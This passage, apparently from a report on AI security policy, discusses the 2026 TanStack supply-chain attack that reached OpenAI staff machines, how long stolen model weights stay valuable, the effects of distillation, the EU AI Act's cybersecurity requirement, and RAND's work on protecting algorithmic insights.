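Thieves can also get keys and passwords through the free software that programmers install. In May 2026, self-spreading malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised 84 versions of packages from TanStack, a set of programming tools. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* attributes the attack to a group known as TeamPCP.

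The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), it got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had obtained users' data or its intellectual property, or had used the stolen credentials. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company replaced them as a precaution, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps.

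OpenAI had already begun to introduce a setting that rejects newly published packages, which gives other people time to find malware in them, but the two computers didn't have it yet. The worm infected anyone who installed the wrong package, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the attackers were looking for models. It still got inside one of the most closely watched AI companies. RAND's SL2 keeps weights off employees' computers so that an attacker who controls one still has to reach the weights elsewhere.

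### How long a stolen model stays valuable

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies. Open models also reduce the value of stealing a better one. Suppose that a closed model is worth v more per month to a thief than the best model he can download, that open models will catch up in T months, and that he needs t months to carry out the theft. The weights are then worth about

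v × (T − t).

If v is $5 million a month and the theft takes two months, the weights are worth $30 million with a lead of eight months and $10 million with a lead of four. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the lead for 2025 was four to eight months. These values are low for a rival company, which could use the stolen model as a starting point for its own. They may also be too low for a government that wants to attack before its enemies have repaired their software.

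If a laboratory distils Claude and publishes the result, this also shortens T and gives everyone else less reason to steal the original. But the copy lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges it is trained on hardly mention those subjects.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with "an adequate level of cybersecurity". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act asks companies to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including dishonest employees and outsiders not backed by a state. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already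 public.

"Adequate" is a vague standard, and someone has to check whether a company meets it. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that such rules work only with capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement.

The methods behind a model may stay valuable for longer than its weights. A technique that makes training cheaper can improve every later model, whereas a stolen copy soon becomes outdated. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five security levels for it, similar to those for weights. But limits on outgoing data do little to protect an idea that an engineer can explain in a short conversation.
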